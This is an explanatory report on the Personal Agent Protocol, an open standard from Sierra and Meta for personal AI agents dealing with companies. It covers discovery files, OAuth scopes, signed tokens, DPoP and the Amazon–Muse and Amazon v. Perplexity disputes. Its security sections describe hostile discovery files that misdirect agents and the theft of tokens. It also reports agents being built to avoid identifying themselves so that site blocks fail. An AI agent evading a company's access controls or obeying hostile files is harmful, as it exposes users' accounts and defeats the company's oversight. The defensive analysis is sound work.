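# The Personal Agent Protocol: the open standard from Sierra and Meta for personal AI agents

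## What Sierra and Meta announced

The Personal Agent Protocol, "Poppy" for short, is an open standard for dealings between a person's AI agent and a company. It covers how the agent finds the company, how it signs in on the person's behalf and what it may do there. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents for businesses, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, announced it on 6 October 2026 and released version 1.0 in mid-November.

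The official Personal Agent Protocol website illustrates the protocol with a fictional shop, Manzanita Supply, and a fictional AI agent, Atlas. A customer asks Atlas to return a jacket that isn't warm enough. Atlas first fetches a small file, poppy.json, from a fixed address on the shop's website. The file gives the shop's name, the address of the shop's own customer-service agent and the place where customers sign in. Atlas then asks the shop's agent about a return, which doesn't require the customer to sign in. When Manzanita needs to look at the order, the customer signs in on Manzanita's own page, without giving Atlas the password. There the customer also chooses whether Atlas may view the account, make changes to it, or both.

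A person with a browser does all this without thinking about it. According to the same website, an AI agent usually gets either no access or full access. The company blocks the agent, as Amazon has blocked Meta's, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do whatever the customer can. In the second case, a customer who only wants to return a jacket also gives the agent access to their saved addresses, order history and quite possibly a stored card.

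Poppy allows levels of access between those two extremes. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest has signed in, and accept a booking only with the guest's approval.

### Who decides what

Every such visit involves three parties. The first is the user, whom the agent acts for. The user picks the agent, signs in, chooses how much access to give it, and can revoke that access later.

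The personal agent is the AI system that carries out the task. In the example, this is Atlas. It makes few decisions about access. It chooses which of the company's entry points to use for the task and determines when it needs to sign in, and it must stay within the limits the other two set.

The company is the shop, bank or airline that the personal agent deals with, and it has the most choices to make. It decides which personal agents to admit, how users sign in, and whether agents may only view accounts or also change them. It also decides whether to offer the agent its ordinary web pages, a direct connection for software, an AI agent of its own (a company agent), or some mixture. In direct sign-in, the user signs in on the company's page, as the jacket's owner did. A company may also allow mediated sign-in, in which the personal agent signs the user in with the credentials the company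 asks for, such as an email address and password.

An agent has only the access that the company offers to agents and that the user has also granted.

### Sierra and Meta

Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor founded Sierra, which came out of stealth in February 2024. *Bret Taylor's Sierra launches AI bots to do customers' bidding* (Hemmadi, 2024) named Sonos and WeightWatchers among Sierra's first customers and described the product as bots that serve a business's own customers. Fortune (2024) reported that Sierra built the agents for its clients because it believed many companies, even very large ones, have neither the staff nor the wish to build their own. Bavor said that most people would likewise rather buy a couch than build one from lumber and fabric.

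Before they founded Sierra, Bavor was a longtime executive at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Taylor held senior jobs at several technology companies. According to *Bret Taylor*, his profile page on Sierra's site, he co-created Google Maps at Google, then became chief technology officer of Facebook and later co-CEO of Salesforce. He sits on OpenAI's board and, according to Hemmadi, was also on Shopify's in 2024. At the end of October 2026, Sierra said its annual recurring revenue was above $400 million, more than $150 million of which it had added in the third quarter.

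Meta brings the customer's agent, Muse, which it launched on 8 September 2026, four weeks before the protocol. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal AI agent "built for everyone", though *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that it was limited at launch to adults in the United States. People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can send an email, book a trip or take on longer projects such as a year's exercise plan. It opens a browser, fills in forms and negotiates for the user from a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer that holds both the agent and the user's data.

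Sierra's agents work for companies, and Muse works for individuals who want something from companies. Each firm's product becomes more useful if the two kinds of agent have an orderly way to interact. That is reason enough for the partnership, and also a reason to read the firms' account of its benefits with some care.

### The technical terms

A protocol is an agreed set of rules that separate pieces of software use to exchange messages. People with different email providers can write to each other because their providers follow the same rules. PayPal's *Making Sense of the AI Shopping Protocol Moment* (2026) uses the word this way for the specifications that govern how AI agents, merchants and payment systems interact. Once the maker of Atlas adds support for Poppy, Atlas can work with any company that also supports it, without a separate agreement for each one.

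An API, or application programming interface, is a way for software to use a company's systems without the pictures, menus and buttons that people need on a web page. The software sends a short request, such as an order number and the word "return", and gets a short answer back. Muse uses both web pages and APIs. PPC Land describes a browser mode that fills in forms on any site as a person would, and connections to Shopify and the payments company Stripe that exchange structured data. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas, whom PPC Land cites, finds that Muse's product searches by browsing work almost anywhere but are slow and break easily. Structured connections are exact, but each one has to be built first.

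OAuth is the widely used standard that lets a user give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. For example, when a photo-printing service needs pictures from someone's Google account, it sends that person to a Google page to sign in and agree. The service can then get the photos but not the email. In the same way, the jacket's owner signs in on Manzanita's page and gives Atlas limited access to the account.

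The software receives a token instead of the password. A token is a piece of data that the software sends with its requests to show what access it has. It works like a hotel key card, which opens certain doors for a certain time and can be cancelled by the front desk. Poppy uses a short-lived session token for API calls and for conversations with a company agent. The company signs the token cryptographically, so a forged or altered one fails the check. The underlying access can last much longer than the token, until the user or the company revokes it.

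A scope is a named permission, and a token carries one or more of them. The first draft's example for Manzanita had only two, *poppy:read* for viewing and *poppy:write* for making changes. Version 1.0 allows finer ones. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026) reproduces the specification's example, in which *orders:read* covers seeing orders and returns, *orders:write* covers exchanging or returning items, and a separate scope covers saved shipping addresses. The jacket's owner could give Atlas the first two scopes without giving it access to saved addresses.

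OpenAPI and MCP are two ways to describe an API so that software can use it without a programmer reading the manual first. An OpenAPI description is a file that lists every request the API accepts, what each request needs and what the API sends back. An entry for returning a product might require an order number and a reason, and specify that the response includes a shipping label. The AI company Anthropic designed MCP, the Model Context Protocol, for language models. It presents a system's functions as tools, each with a plain-language description, which the model can choose to call. A shop might offer one tool for looking up an order and another for starting a return.

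A company that already has an OpenAPI or MCP interface lists it in poppy.json and keeps its format, so Poppy replaces neither OpenAPI nor MCP. This makes the standard easier to adopt, but Poppy's core doesn't define what a return request looks like. Two shops can follow the standard faithfully and still expect quite different data from Atlas.

### What the first announcement contained

Sierra presented the protocol at its conference, Sierra Summit, in San Francisco. Taylor and Bavor wrote the accompanying post. The first partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. No specification was available yet, but Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reported that version 0.1 was due later that month.

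The announcement set out the design, most of which has survived. Sessions run on OAuth. An agent can start as a guest to check stock or ask about a returns policy. If the customer then signs in, they choose whether to give the agent read-only or write access. The same session continues after the sign-in, so a question asked before it and an order changed after it count as a single visit. The company chooses whether the agent connects through its website, its APIs or a company agent.

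Meta's statement focused more on what companies would gain. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta as saying the protocol would handle authentication, "empower consumers", and give companies visibility into what personal agents do on their websites, through their APIs and with their company agents. It would also be "open for anyone to implement". Hutchinson interpreted the effort as an attempt to persuade more websites to give Muse access. The timing supports that interpretation, because Meta's agent was a month old and its usefulness depended on which sites admitted it.

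Sierra and Meta left three things for later: more detailed permissions, push notifications (messages that a company sends without waiting for the agent to ask, for example when a refund arrives) and payments. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, a commentary from an adviser on technology and AI governance, argued that "those are the parts where the money is", because whoever sets the default permissions or is part of the session when a payment goes through is in a strong position to charge for it. That is a good reason to watch how the gaps are filled, though it may be too suspicious as an explanation of why these parts were postponed, since payments are hard and a first draft can't cover everything.

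### From draft to version 1.0

Sierra published version 0.1 of the draft on 9 October, three days after the announcement and sooner than promised, along with the names of 35 more partners. According to a review two days later by poppy.md, an independent site that tracks the standard, the draft specified the discovery document (the file poppy.json), sign-in through OAuth, session tokens, and the routes for APIs and for conversations (*Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)*, 2026). It carried the Apache License 2.0, a common open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and build on the text, including commercially. At that point, users could still choose only between read-only and write access.

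Further drafts followed within the month, though their dates are hard to find. When Park looked at the discovery documents of three Shopify shops and the banking service Mercury on 17 November, all four used version 0.4. Version 1.0 was already out by then, and the two versions are incompatible, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used those documents.

Sierra's post on version 1.0 is dated 13 November, but according to Park, the protocol's changelog gives the date as 14 November. Either way, version 1.0 came less than six weeks after the public announcement. It went into use immediately, with support turned on for all Muse users and all Shopify merchants.

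In those weeks the partners had tested the drafts on real websites, APIs and agents, and Park lists the resulting changes. Companies can now start with the basic functions and add others in stages. The specification uses the existing standards it builds on more cleanly, and companies have more ways to guide agents and get feedback from them. Version 1.0 also adds extensions, which are optional and leave the core unchanged, so an industry can add what it needs without requiring others to do the same. Shopify helped write one for commerce.

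Of the three things the first announcement postponed, finer permissions have arrived. Push notifications, signed approvals and payments tied to those approvals are still on the roadmap. A signed approval would let a company verify that the user agreed to a particular action. Muse can already pay with saved cards through Stripe's Link service, as it could before Poppy existed.

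## Why companies and personal agents came into conflict

Muse could shop before Poppy existed because an agent with a browser doesn't need a shop's cooperation. If a task requires an account, the agent signs in, often with the user's password.

The customer can tell the agent to look up one delivery and do nothing else, but the shop doesn't receive that instruction. It sees an ordinary signed-in visit and can't tell which clicks are the agent's, so it can't let the agent read orders but not change them.

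If the shop doesn't want to give agents full access, its only alternative is to detect automated visitors, for instance by how fast they click or with a puzzle meant to be hard for software, and block them all. This stops harmless price checks as well as unwanted purchases.

Amazon had tried to set a compromise in its terms of service, which require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent may therefore compare prices but not sign in. The rule is reasonable, but Amazon can't easily apply it to an agent that doesn't identify itself.

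### Amazon blocks Muse

According to PPC Land, Muse asks before it spends money, and it pays with a card generated for that one purchase. Those precautions protect the user, but they didn't satisfy Amazon.

On 20 September, twelve days after Meta launched the agent, Muse users on Amazon began to see a popup. The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026) quotes its message as "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse entirely. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

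Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it Muse would use the store, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse seemed to capture customers' sign-in details.

The complaint about notice is the weakest. Companies don't usually warn every website before they release a browser, though most browsers don't buy things on their own. The lack of identification is more serious, because Amazon can't apply any rule, even a generous one, to agents it can't identify.

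Meta says the AI agent can't see secure login details or card information. Muse could sign in the way a password manager does, by filling in the form without showing the password to the language model that steers it. This would protect against a model that leaks a password or types it into the wrong page. But Amazon's objection could still be valid, because Meta's service would have to hold the password somewhere, and Amazon was worried about another company collecting its customers' login details.

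Meta also replied more broadly that when a company turns away a personal agent, it also turns away the customer using it, as Neely (2026) summarises in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*.

Within days of Amazon's block on Meta's agent, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to shut out Google's and OpenAI's agents too. By mid-October, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from the company Instinct reportedly couldn't use Amazon either, according to a Verge report quoted at length in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026).

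### Accidents, bans and fees

Amazon meant to block Muse, but Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy had agreed to let it shop on their sites. Purchases there could still fail. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes agents getting stuck on human-verification prompts even at Walmart. Companies built those checks to stop fraudsters and scrapers, which copy data in bulk. Shopping agents are also software clicking through a website, so the checks catch them too. A shop's agreement to let an agent in doesn't help if its security system can't recognise that agent.

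Other companies had restricted agents for different reasons. Yelp, the review site, told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep agents out of customer accounts because of security concerns. Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. Some users found that Cars.com and Amtrak no longer worked with their agents, although neither company appears to have explained why.

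These are separate disputes. A bank that fears theft might accept an agent that can read balances but can't move money, but Yelp wants a fee however well the agent behaves.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon had already spent most of a year in court over the AI assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, when it blocked Muse. The assistant, which is optional, can find and buy products for the user. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon asked Perplexity around the end of 2024 to stop using AI agents in its store, and that Perplexity agreed but resumed when it released Comet.

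Perplexity also declined to name the assistant in its user-agent string, the text that browsing software sends to identify itself to a website. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that this would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Where a company bans agents, developers have little incentive to identify theirs honestly, because doing so only makes the ban easier to enforce.

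Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their credentials (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

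The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, a temporary order barring Comet's assistant from its store during the case. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if users had given permission, though she thought the question was close. Eight days later the appeals court suspended the order, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues note in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard* (2026) that the injunction never took effect.

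At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung offered a possible analogy in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy." Judge John Hinderaker said that a 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity. Chesney had focused on whose permission counted. The appeals judges asked who had accessed Amazon's computers in the first place. WSGR, the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, sets out their reasoning step by step:

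1. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers.
2. Once a page has loaded, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshots and tell the assistant what to do on the page.
4. At no point do Perplexity's servers communicate with Amazon's.

Perplexity therefore hadn't accessed Amazon's computers directly. It hadn't accessed them through the assistant either, because the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so the user who runs it is the one accessing Amazon.

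Another reason for the judges' caution was that the CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct counted as hacking, its users might be guilty of helping. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

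The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically right. The decision is right about how Comet works, but the distinction it draws has an odd result. If two customers tell an agent to order the same toaster, the agent's maker may face a hacking claim in one case and not in the other because of where the browser runs.

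Muse's virtual machine is in the cloud, so the browser that contacts a shop isn't on the user's own device. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit, which is hard to reconcile with Muse's design. The Ninth Circuit expressly limited its decision to Comet's assistant and the facts before it, so Meta can't simply rely on Perplexity's victory.

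On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, and the court refused on 10 September. Amazon then amended its complaint. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it now alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This is one side's allegation, but it could matter a great deal because the ruling relies heavily on a description of which computer communicates with which.

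### May a company refuse an agent its customer has chosen?

For now, Amazon can still block agents by technical means. The Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon probably couldn't use one particular law against Perplexity, but it didn't order Amazon to serve Comet's users. A footnote in the opinion also preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The wording of the popup fits this approach, since Amazon told Muse users that its customers "have agreed" to the conditions the agent was violating.

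Contract law can be effective here. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022 hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling on the hacking law, but later that year the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon could also try trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with someone's property that companies have applied to their servers.

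Whether a company should have this power is a harder question. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, cites Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and sees problems on both sides. If every website can impose conditions with legal force, ordinary people risk breaking the law whenever they visit a site without checking its rules. But Amazon made its wishes clear, and companies need to be able to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman also asks what happens to Perplexity's users, because the court protected Perplexity by deciding that they are the ones who access Amazon, which makes them the more obvious people to sue.

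It would be surprising for Amazon to sue its own shoppers over how they shop.

It would be expensive and would drive customers away, so the technical block is likely to remain its main tool. Poppy also leaves companies free to refuse agents.

### The argument for a shared standard

Poppy's backers begin their case with this stalemate. A company that blocks agents loses sales and causes the user's task to fail, while one that gives them full access loses control and exposes the user to needless risk. Meanwhile, the company pays to detect agents and the agent's maker pays to evade detection. A common scheme with several levels of access would let each company choose how much access to give agents, and agents would have less reason to hide.

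The weakest part of the argument is the claim that blocking agents hurts the company. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects a split between retailers that depend on advertising and add-on purchases, such as Amazon, and those that don't. An agent doesn't look at adverts, or at least doesn't buy a phone case because one appeared next to the phone. SiliconANGLE estimated that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue.

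An example with invented numbers shows why a shop might block agents. Suppose the shop earns $4 on an average order, plus $1 from adverts and add-ons when the customer browses in person. A hundred orders through agents bring in $400. If the shop blocks agents and 90 of those customers return to order in person, it earns $450. Blocking agents reduces its earnings only if more than 20 of the hundred customers go elsewhere. A shop that earns nothing from browsing would earn less by blocking agents if even one customer left.

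The calculation leaves out any extra orders that agents might bring. Perplexity argued that easier shopping means more sales for Amazon, as Roth reports in *Amazon and Perplexity have kicked off the great AI web browser fight*. That may be true, but Amazon can pursue the same sales with its own assistant, which keeps customers on Amazon's pages. In May 2026 it put Alexa for Shopping into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Blocking Muse therefore looks like a sensible commercial choice for Amazon, whatever the merits of the security complaints.

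A company can admit agents and still control what customers see. Manic (2026) points out in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. This makes agents more attractive to a shop, but the arrangement is worse for the user, who may believe that Muse has searched the whole store when it has picked the best item from a list the store prepared.

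Full access is bad for the company and risky for the user, but it suits the agent's maker, because the agent can work on any site without the maker having to negotiate access. Meta had little reason to want limits on Muse until companies began to block it.

The claim about wasted effort has better support. Amazon's technical blocks and cease-and-desist letter failed to keep Comet out. Accidental blocks at Walmart prevented sales that both the shop and the customer wanted. Neely adds that people may also have to prove more often that they aren't robots as companies tighten their checks. The court ruling could make detection even harder. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, argues that it gives developers a strong incentive to build agents that work through the user's own browser and device, where their visits look most like the user's.

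A standard would reduce this waste when agents identify themselves and companies choose to admit them. Scrapers and fraudsters won't sign up, so companies will still need their defences, and a company that wants no agents at all will still have to look for them.

Even those companies could manage without a common standard, as Meta's agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy show. Small agent makers and small shops have the most to gain from common rules, because a small agent maker can't negotiate with thousands of shops and a small shop can't assess every new agent. A bank might also gain, if it trusts the limits enough to let an agent see an account but not move money. Yelp has little to gain until the standard includes a way to charge. The same is true of Amazon as long as its customers keep coming back without their agents.

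## How agent and company find and recognise each other

Before Manzanita can let an agent see orders but not change them, it has to know that its visitor is an agent and which agent it is. The agent needs information too, such as whether the shop admits agents and where to connect.

Poppy handles this in three parts. Discovery is how Atlas finds out what Manzanita offers to agents. Identity is how Manzanita finds out that the caller is Atlas. The session is how Manzanita knows that a request to return a jacket belongs to the same visit as a question about returns a minute earlier.

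A company can have one of these without the others. A shop might know that Atlas is calling but confuse two of Atlas's users if it can't tell their visits apart. Or it might keep every visit separate without knowing whose software is making them, which is roughly the position Amazon said it was in with Muse.

### The discovery document

Atlas adds the path /.well-known/poppy.json to Manzanita's domain name, manzanitasupply.example, and requests the file at that address. Web standards reserve the ".well-known" folder for files that software needs to find without searching. Manzanita publishes the file on its own website, so Atlas doesn't need a central register of companies.

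Here is part of such a file in the 1.0 format. It adapts to Manzanita the specification's example, which *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* reproduces:

```json
{
  "protocol_version": "1.0",
  "organization": {
    "name": "Manzanita Supply",
    "domain": "manzanitasupply.example",
    "logo_uri": "https://manzanitasupply.example/logo.png"
  },
  "auth": {
    "scopes": {
      "orders:read": "See your orders and returns",
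      "orders:write": "Exchange or return items"
    },
    "scope_hints": {
      "orders:write": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The *protocol_version* field gives the version of the rules that the file follows. Atlas needs it because companies don't all use the same version yet, and different versions put the same information in different places. In draft 0.1, the permissions were a bare list inside an entry for direct sign-in, but in 1.0 they are directly under *auth*, each with a description. An agent that looks in the wrong place finds no permissions.

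The name and logo under *organization* are for display, for instance when Atlas shows the user which shop it has found. They don't prove the company's identity, since anyone can copy them. The domain is more useful because Atlas can compare it with the address it fetched the file from.

The *scopes* field lists the permissions Atlas may request, each with a short explanation for the user. The *scope_hints* field gives some of the same information in a form software can use without interpreting a sentence. Here it marks *orders:write* as a permission that involves personal data and allows irreversible changes.

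A full file also lists the company's interfaces. Manzanita's includes the address where Atlas can ask the company agent about the jacket.

### Why the sign-in server has to point back

Atlas also needs the address where the user should sign in. The example on the Personal Agent Protocol's official website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, lists this address, auth.manzanitasupply.example, as the *issuer* because the server there issues the tokens. The example follows draft 0.1, and some details may have changed in version 1.0.

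Anyone can publish a poppy.json file and put any address in it. Suppose a fraudster registers manzanita-supply.example, with a hyphen, and copies the shop's pages. The fraudster's file lists the real shop's sign-in server but the fraudster's own address for APIs and conversations.

If Atlas simply followed this file, it would send the user to the real sign-in page. The user would see the right address in the browser, sign in and grant access. Atlas would then send the fraudster the new token and whatever the user wanted to discuss.

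To prevent this, Atlas fetches a second file, from the sign-in server. The file gives the addresses for signing in, getting tokens and revoking them, and a list called *poppy_domains* of the domains the server works for. Atlas checks that the issuer in this file matches the one in poppy.json, and that the list includes the domain where it started. The real server lists manzanitasupply.example, without the hyphen, so Atlas stops before the user sees a sign-in page.

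The fraudster can't edit the real server's list. They could set up a hostile sign-in server and put the real shop's domain on its list, but the real shop's poppy.json doesn't point to that server, so an agent that starts at the real shop never reaches it. Because *poppy_domains* is a list, a company with several websites can still use one sign-in server for all of them.

A fraudster who runs both the fake shop and a matching sign-in server passes the check, because the two files agree. The user then faces an ordinary phishing page, which may ask for their Manzanita password. The check confirms only that a website and a sign-in server belong together, not that the shop is the one the user had in mind, so Atlas has to start with the right domain. If Atlas keeps a record of where the user has shopped before, it may do this better than a person, who can overlook a hyphen.

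An intruder who takes over Manzanita's real website can change poppy.json to point to a hostile sign-in server that lists Manzanita's domain in return. But the same intruder could replace the sign-in link that human customers click, so Poppy is about as safe against this attack as the website itself.

An attacker can also use a discovery document against the agent that reads it. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software kits for building agents and companies' systems. Charles's company, Datalayer, released the kits three days after draft 0.1 appeared. They reject any file that contains the same field twice. One program might read the first value and another the last, so a hostile file could pass a check with one address and send the agent to a different one. The kits also limit how large the file can be, how long the agent waits and how many times a website can redirect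 it.

A subtler attack uses an address inside the agent maker's own network. An agent that runs in the cloud, as Muse does, might reach machines there that outsiders can't. The kits look up and check each address, then connect to exactly the one they checked, so a fraudster can't swap in another after the check. An independent review of the kits led to several of these precautions, which suggests that other developers could easily miss them too.

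Datalayer wrote the kits in two programming languages and tested all four pairings of agent and company, and each pairing passed all 91 test cases. That is good evidence that developers could build working software from the draft, but little evidence of whether developers at other firms would interpret it the same way, since one firm wrote both kits.

### How the company knows which agent is calling

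Atlas has now identified the company it has reached, but Manzanita can't yet tell who is contacting it. Programs traditionally identify themselves with a user-agent string, the line of text in which Perplexity declined to name Comet's assistant. The string is weak evidence even when developers use it honestly, because any program, including a scraper, can call itself Atlas.

Poppy uses digital signatures. Atlas's service creates a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key with its metadata. In OAuth, this metadata typically includes the software's name and the address where a sign-in page should send the user back. Atlas uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce one. If someone changes a single letter of the message,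 the check fails.

When Atlas contacts Manzanita, it sends a signed statement of who it is. Manzanita checks the signature against Atlas's public key. If the signature is valid, the statement came from someone who holds Atlas's private key.

A thief could still copy the whole statement, including the signature, and send it again, so such statements normally include the intended recipient, an expiry time and a unique number. Naming the recipient stops a dishonest shop from passing Atlas's statement to a bank and posing as Atlas there. The unique number stops a second use, provided the company remembers which numbers it has seen. In Charles's kits, all of a company's servers can share that record. Without a shared record, the thief could send the copy to a server that hadn't seen the original.

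Published keys also greatly reduce administration. In older OAuth arrangements, a developer often registers separately with each company and receives a secret from it. With 50 agents and 10,000 shops, that would take 500,000 registrations. If each agent and shop publishes its own details once, there are only 10,050 sets of details to publish. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft of a different agent protocol, also identifies an agent by its domain, a metadata file and published keys, with no earlier agreement between the parties.

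Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also use signatures to identify agents. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) says these signatures show a shop which agent has arrived, while Poppy shows which customer sent it and what it may do. The division is less clear than this suggests, since Poppy's first draft had its own signed statements.

Distinguishing an agent's identity from its authority is still useful. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, points out that two general methods of registering software with a server establish which software is calling, but not on whose authority. Manzanita can be certain that it is dealing with Atlas and still have no reason to show Atlas anybody's orders.

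### A different identifier for each company

Atlas needs an identifier for its user. If it gave every company the same one, say 4821, Manzanita and a bank could compare records and discover that customer 4821 buys jackets from one and has a mortgage with the other. In draft 0.1, the agent therefore uses a different identifier for its user at each company.

A common way to create such identifiers is to put the user's number, the company's domain and a secret into a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any input into a string of fixed length, and that nobody can feasibly run backwards:

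*identifier = H(secret, user's number, company's domain)*

The same input always gives the same result, so Manzanita can recognise a user who comes back. The bank's domain gives a completely different string. Without Atlas's secret, neither company can work out the other's identifier.

Two companies can match their records if a user gives both the same email or delivery address, so Charles's claim that "a company never learns who the person is elsewhere" is too strong. The identifiers help most when a user asks questions without signing in, or deals with a company that doesn't need their name.

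The agent's maker can link all of a user's identifiers. Meta makes Muse, so separate identifiers can hide a Muse user's shopping from their bank but not from Meta.

### The session

A question about the returns policy doesn't require an account, so the session starts signed out. Atlas sends Manzanita a signed statement to open a session and receives a session token. Manzanita now knows that Atlas is calling, and it can connect later requests to this one. It doesn't know who Atlas is acting for or whether that person is a customer.

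The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a piece of text with three parts: a header that names the signature method, a body with information such as the expiry time, and the company's signature. Signing the text doesn't encrypt it, so anyone who gets hold of an ordinary signed JWT can read it.

Manzanita's servers can check the token's signature and expiry time themselves, which is faster than contacting the sign-in server for every request. But a server that checks only the token can't detect that the user has withdrawn Atlas's access, which is a good reason to keep tokens short-lived. If a token lasts ten minutes, Atlas can keep its access for at most ten minutes after the user withdraws it. Atlas renews its token for as long as the visit continues.

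The same session continues when the user signs in. The official website presents this continuity to companies as a way to understand customers' behaviour across APIs, web pages and conversations. Manzanita could learn that people who ask whether a jacket is warm often send it back. The continuous session helps with customer service, but it also leaves a fuller record of the customer than browsing signed out one day and phoning the shop the next would.

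### What a thief can do with a copied token

Many tokens on the web are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. They tend to leak in ordinary ways, such as when a program records a failed request, including its token, in an error log. The tests for Charles's kits check that no credentials end up in logs, error messages or web addresses. They also check that none reach a language model, because someone might get the model to repeat them.

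Poppy adds a safeguard called DPoP, which ties a token to a key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a proposed internet standard. The token contains a hash of Atlas's public key. For every request, Atlas signs a new proof with its private key. The proof contains the public key, the request's type and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.

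Manzanita computes the fingerprint of the public key in the proof and compares it with the one in the token:

*H(public key in the proof) = fingerprint in the token*

It accepts the request only if the two match and the rest of the proof is in order.

Suppose Atlas gets a token at 7:31 that expires at 7:41, and a thief finds a copy in an error log at 7:34. The thief has several things to try:

1. The thief sends the token by itself. Manzanita refuses it, because there is no proof.
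2. The thief creates a new pair of keys and signs a proof. The signature is valid, but the key's fingerprint doesn't match the one in the token.
3. The thief edits the token to contain the new key's fingerprint. This breaks Manzanita's signature on the token.
4. The thief finds one of Atlas's old proofs in the log and sends it with the token. The proof works only for one address and one type of request, and only for a short time. If Manzanita remembers the proof's unique number, it refuses the copy.

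The thief's best chance is to reuse an old proof. The standard describes how a company can keep a record of used numbers, but a company that doesn't might accept the copy while it is still recent. The proof also doesn't cover the content of the request, so if the order number is there rather than in the address, the thief could put in a different one. An honest agent has to sign a new proof even when it repeats a failed request, as Charles's kits do.

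If the thief also steals the private key, these defences fail, because the thief can sign a fresh proof that passes every check. Manzanita then treats the thief as Atlas. The thief can do whatever the token permits until 7:41. If the user allowed Atlas only to see orders, the thief can read them but can't send anything back.

After 7:41 the thief needs a new token. Signing in also gives Atlas an account token, a longer-lasting credential it can use to get further access without asking the user again. A thief who also has the account token can continue until the user or the company revokes access. In draft 0.1 as Charles implements it, the company replaces the account token each time the agent uses it. If the thief uses it first, Atlas's copy stops working, which at least gives the company a sign that something is wrong.

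Losing the key Atlas uses to sign statements about itself to a thief would be worse. The thief could open signed-out sessions in Atlas's name at any company that supports the protocol, though this alone wouldn't give access to a customer's account. Atlas would have to publish a new public key and withdraw the old one, and the thief could continue at each company until that company picked up the change.

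An agent's maker can keep a private key in a chip that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the agent's computer couldn't copy the key, but could still make the chip sign messages, including proofs with future dates for later use. To block proofs prepared in advance, Fett and colleagues have the company send the agent an unpredictable value and accept only proofs that contain it.

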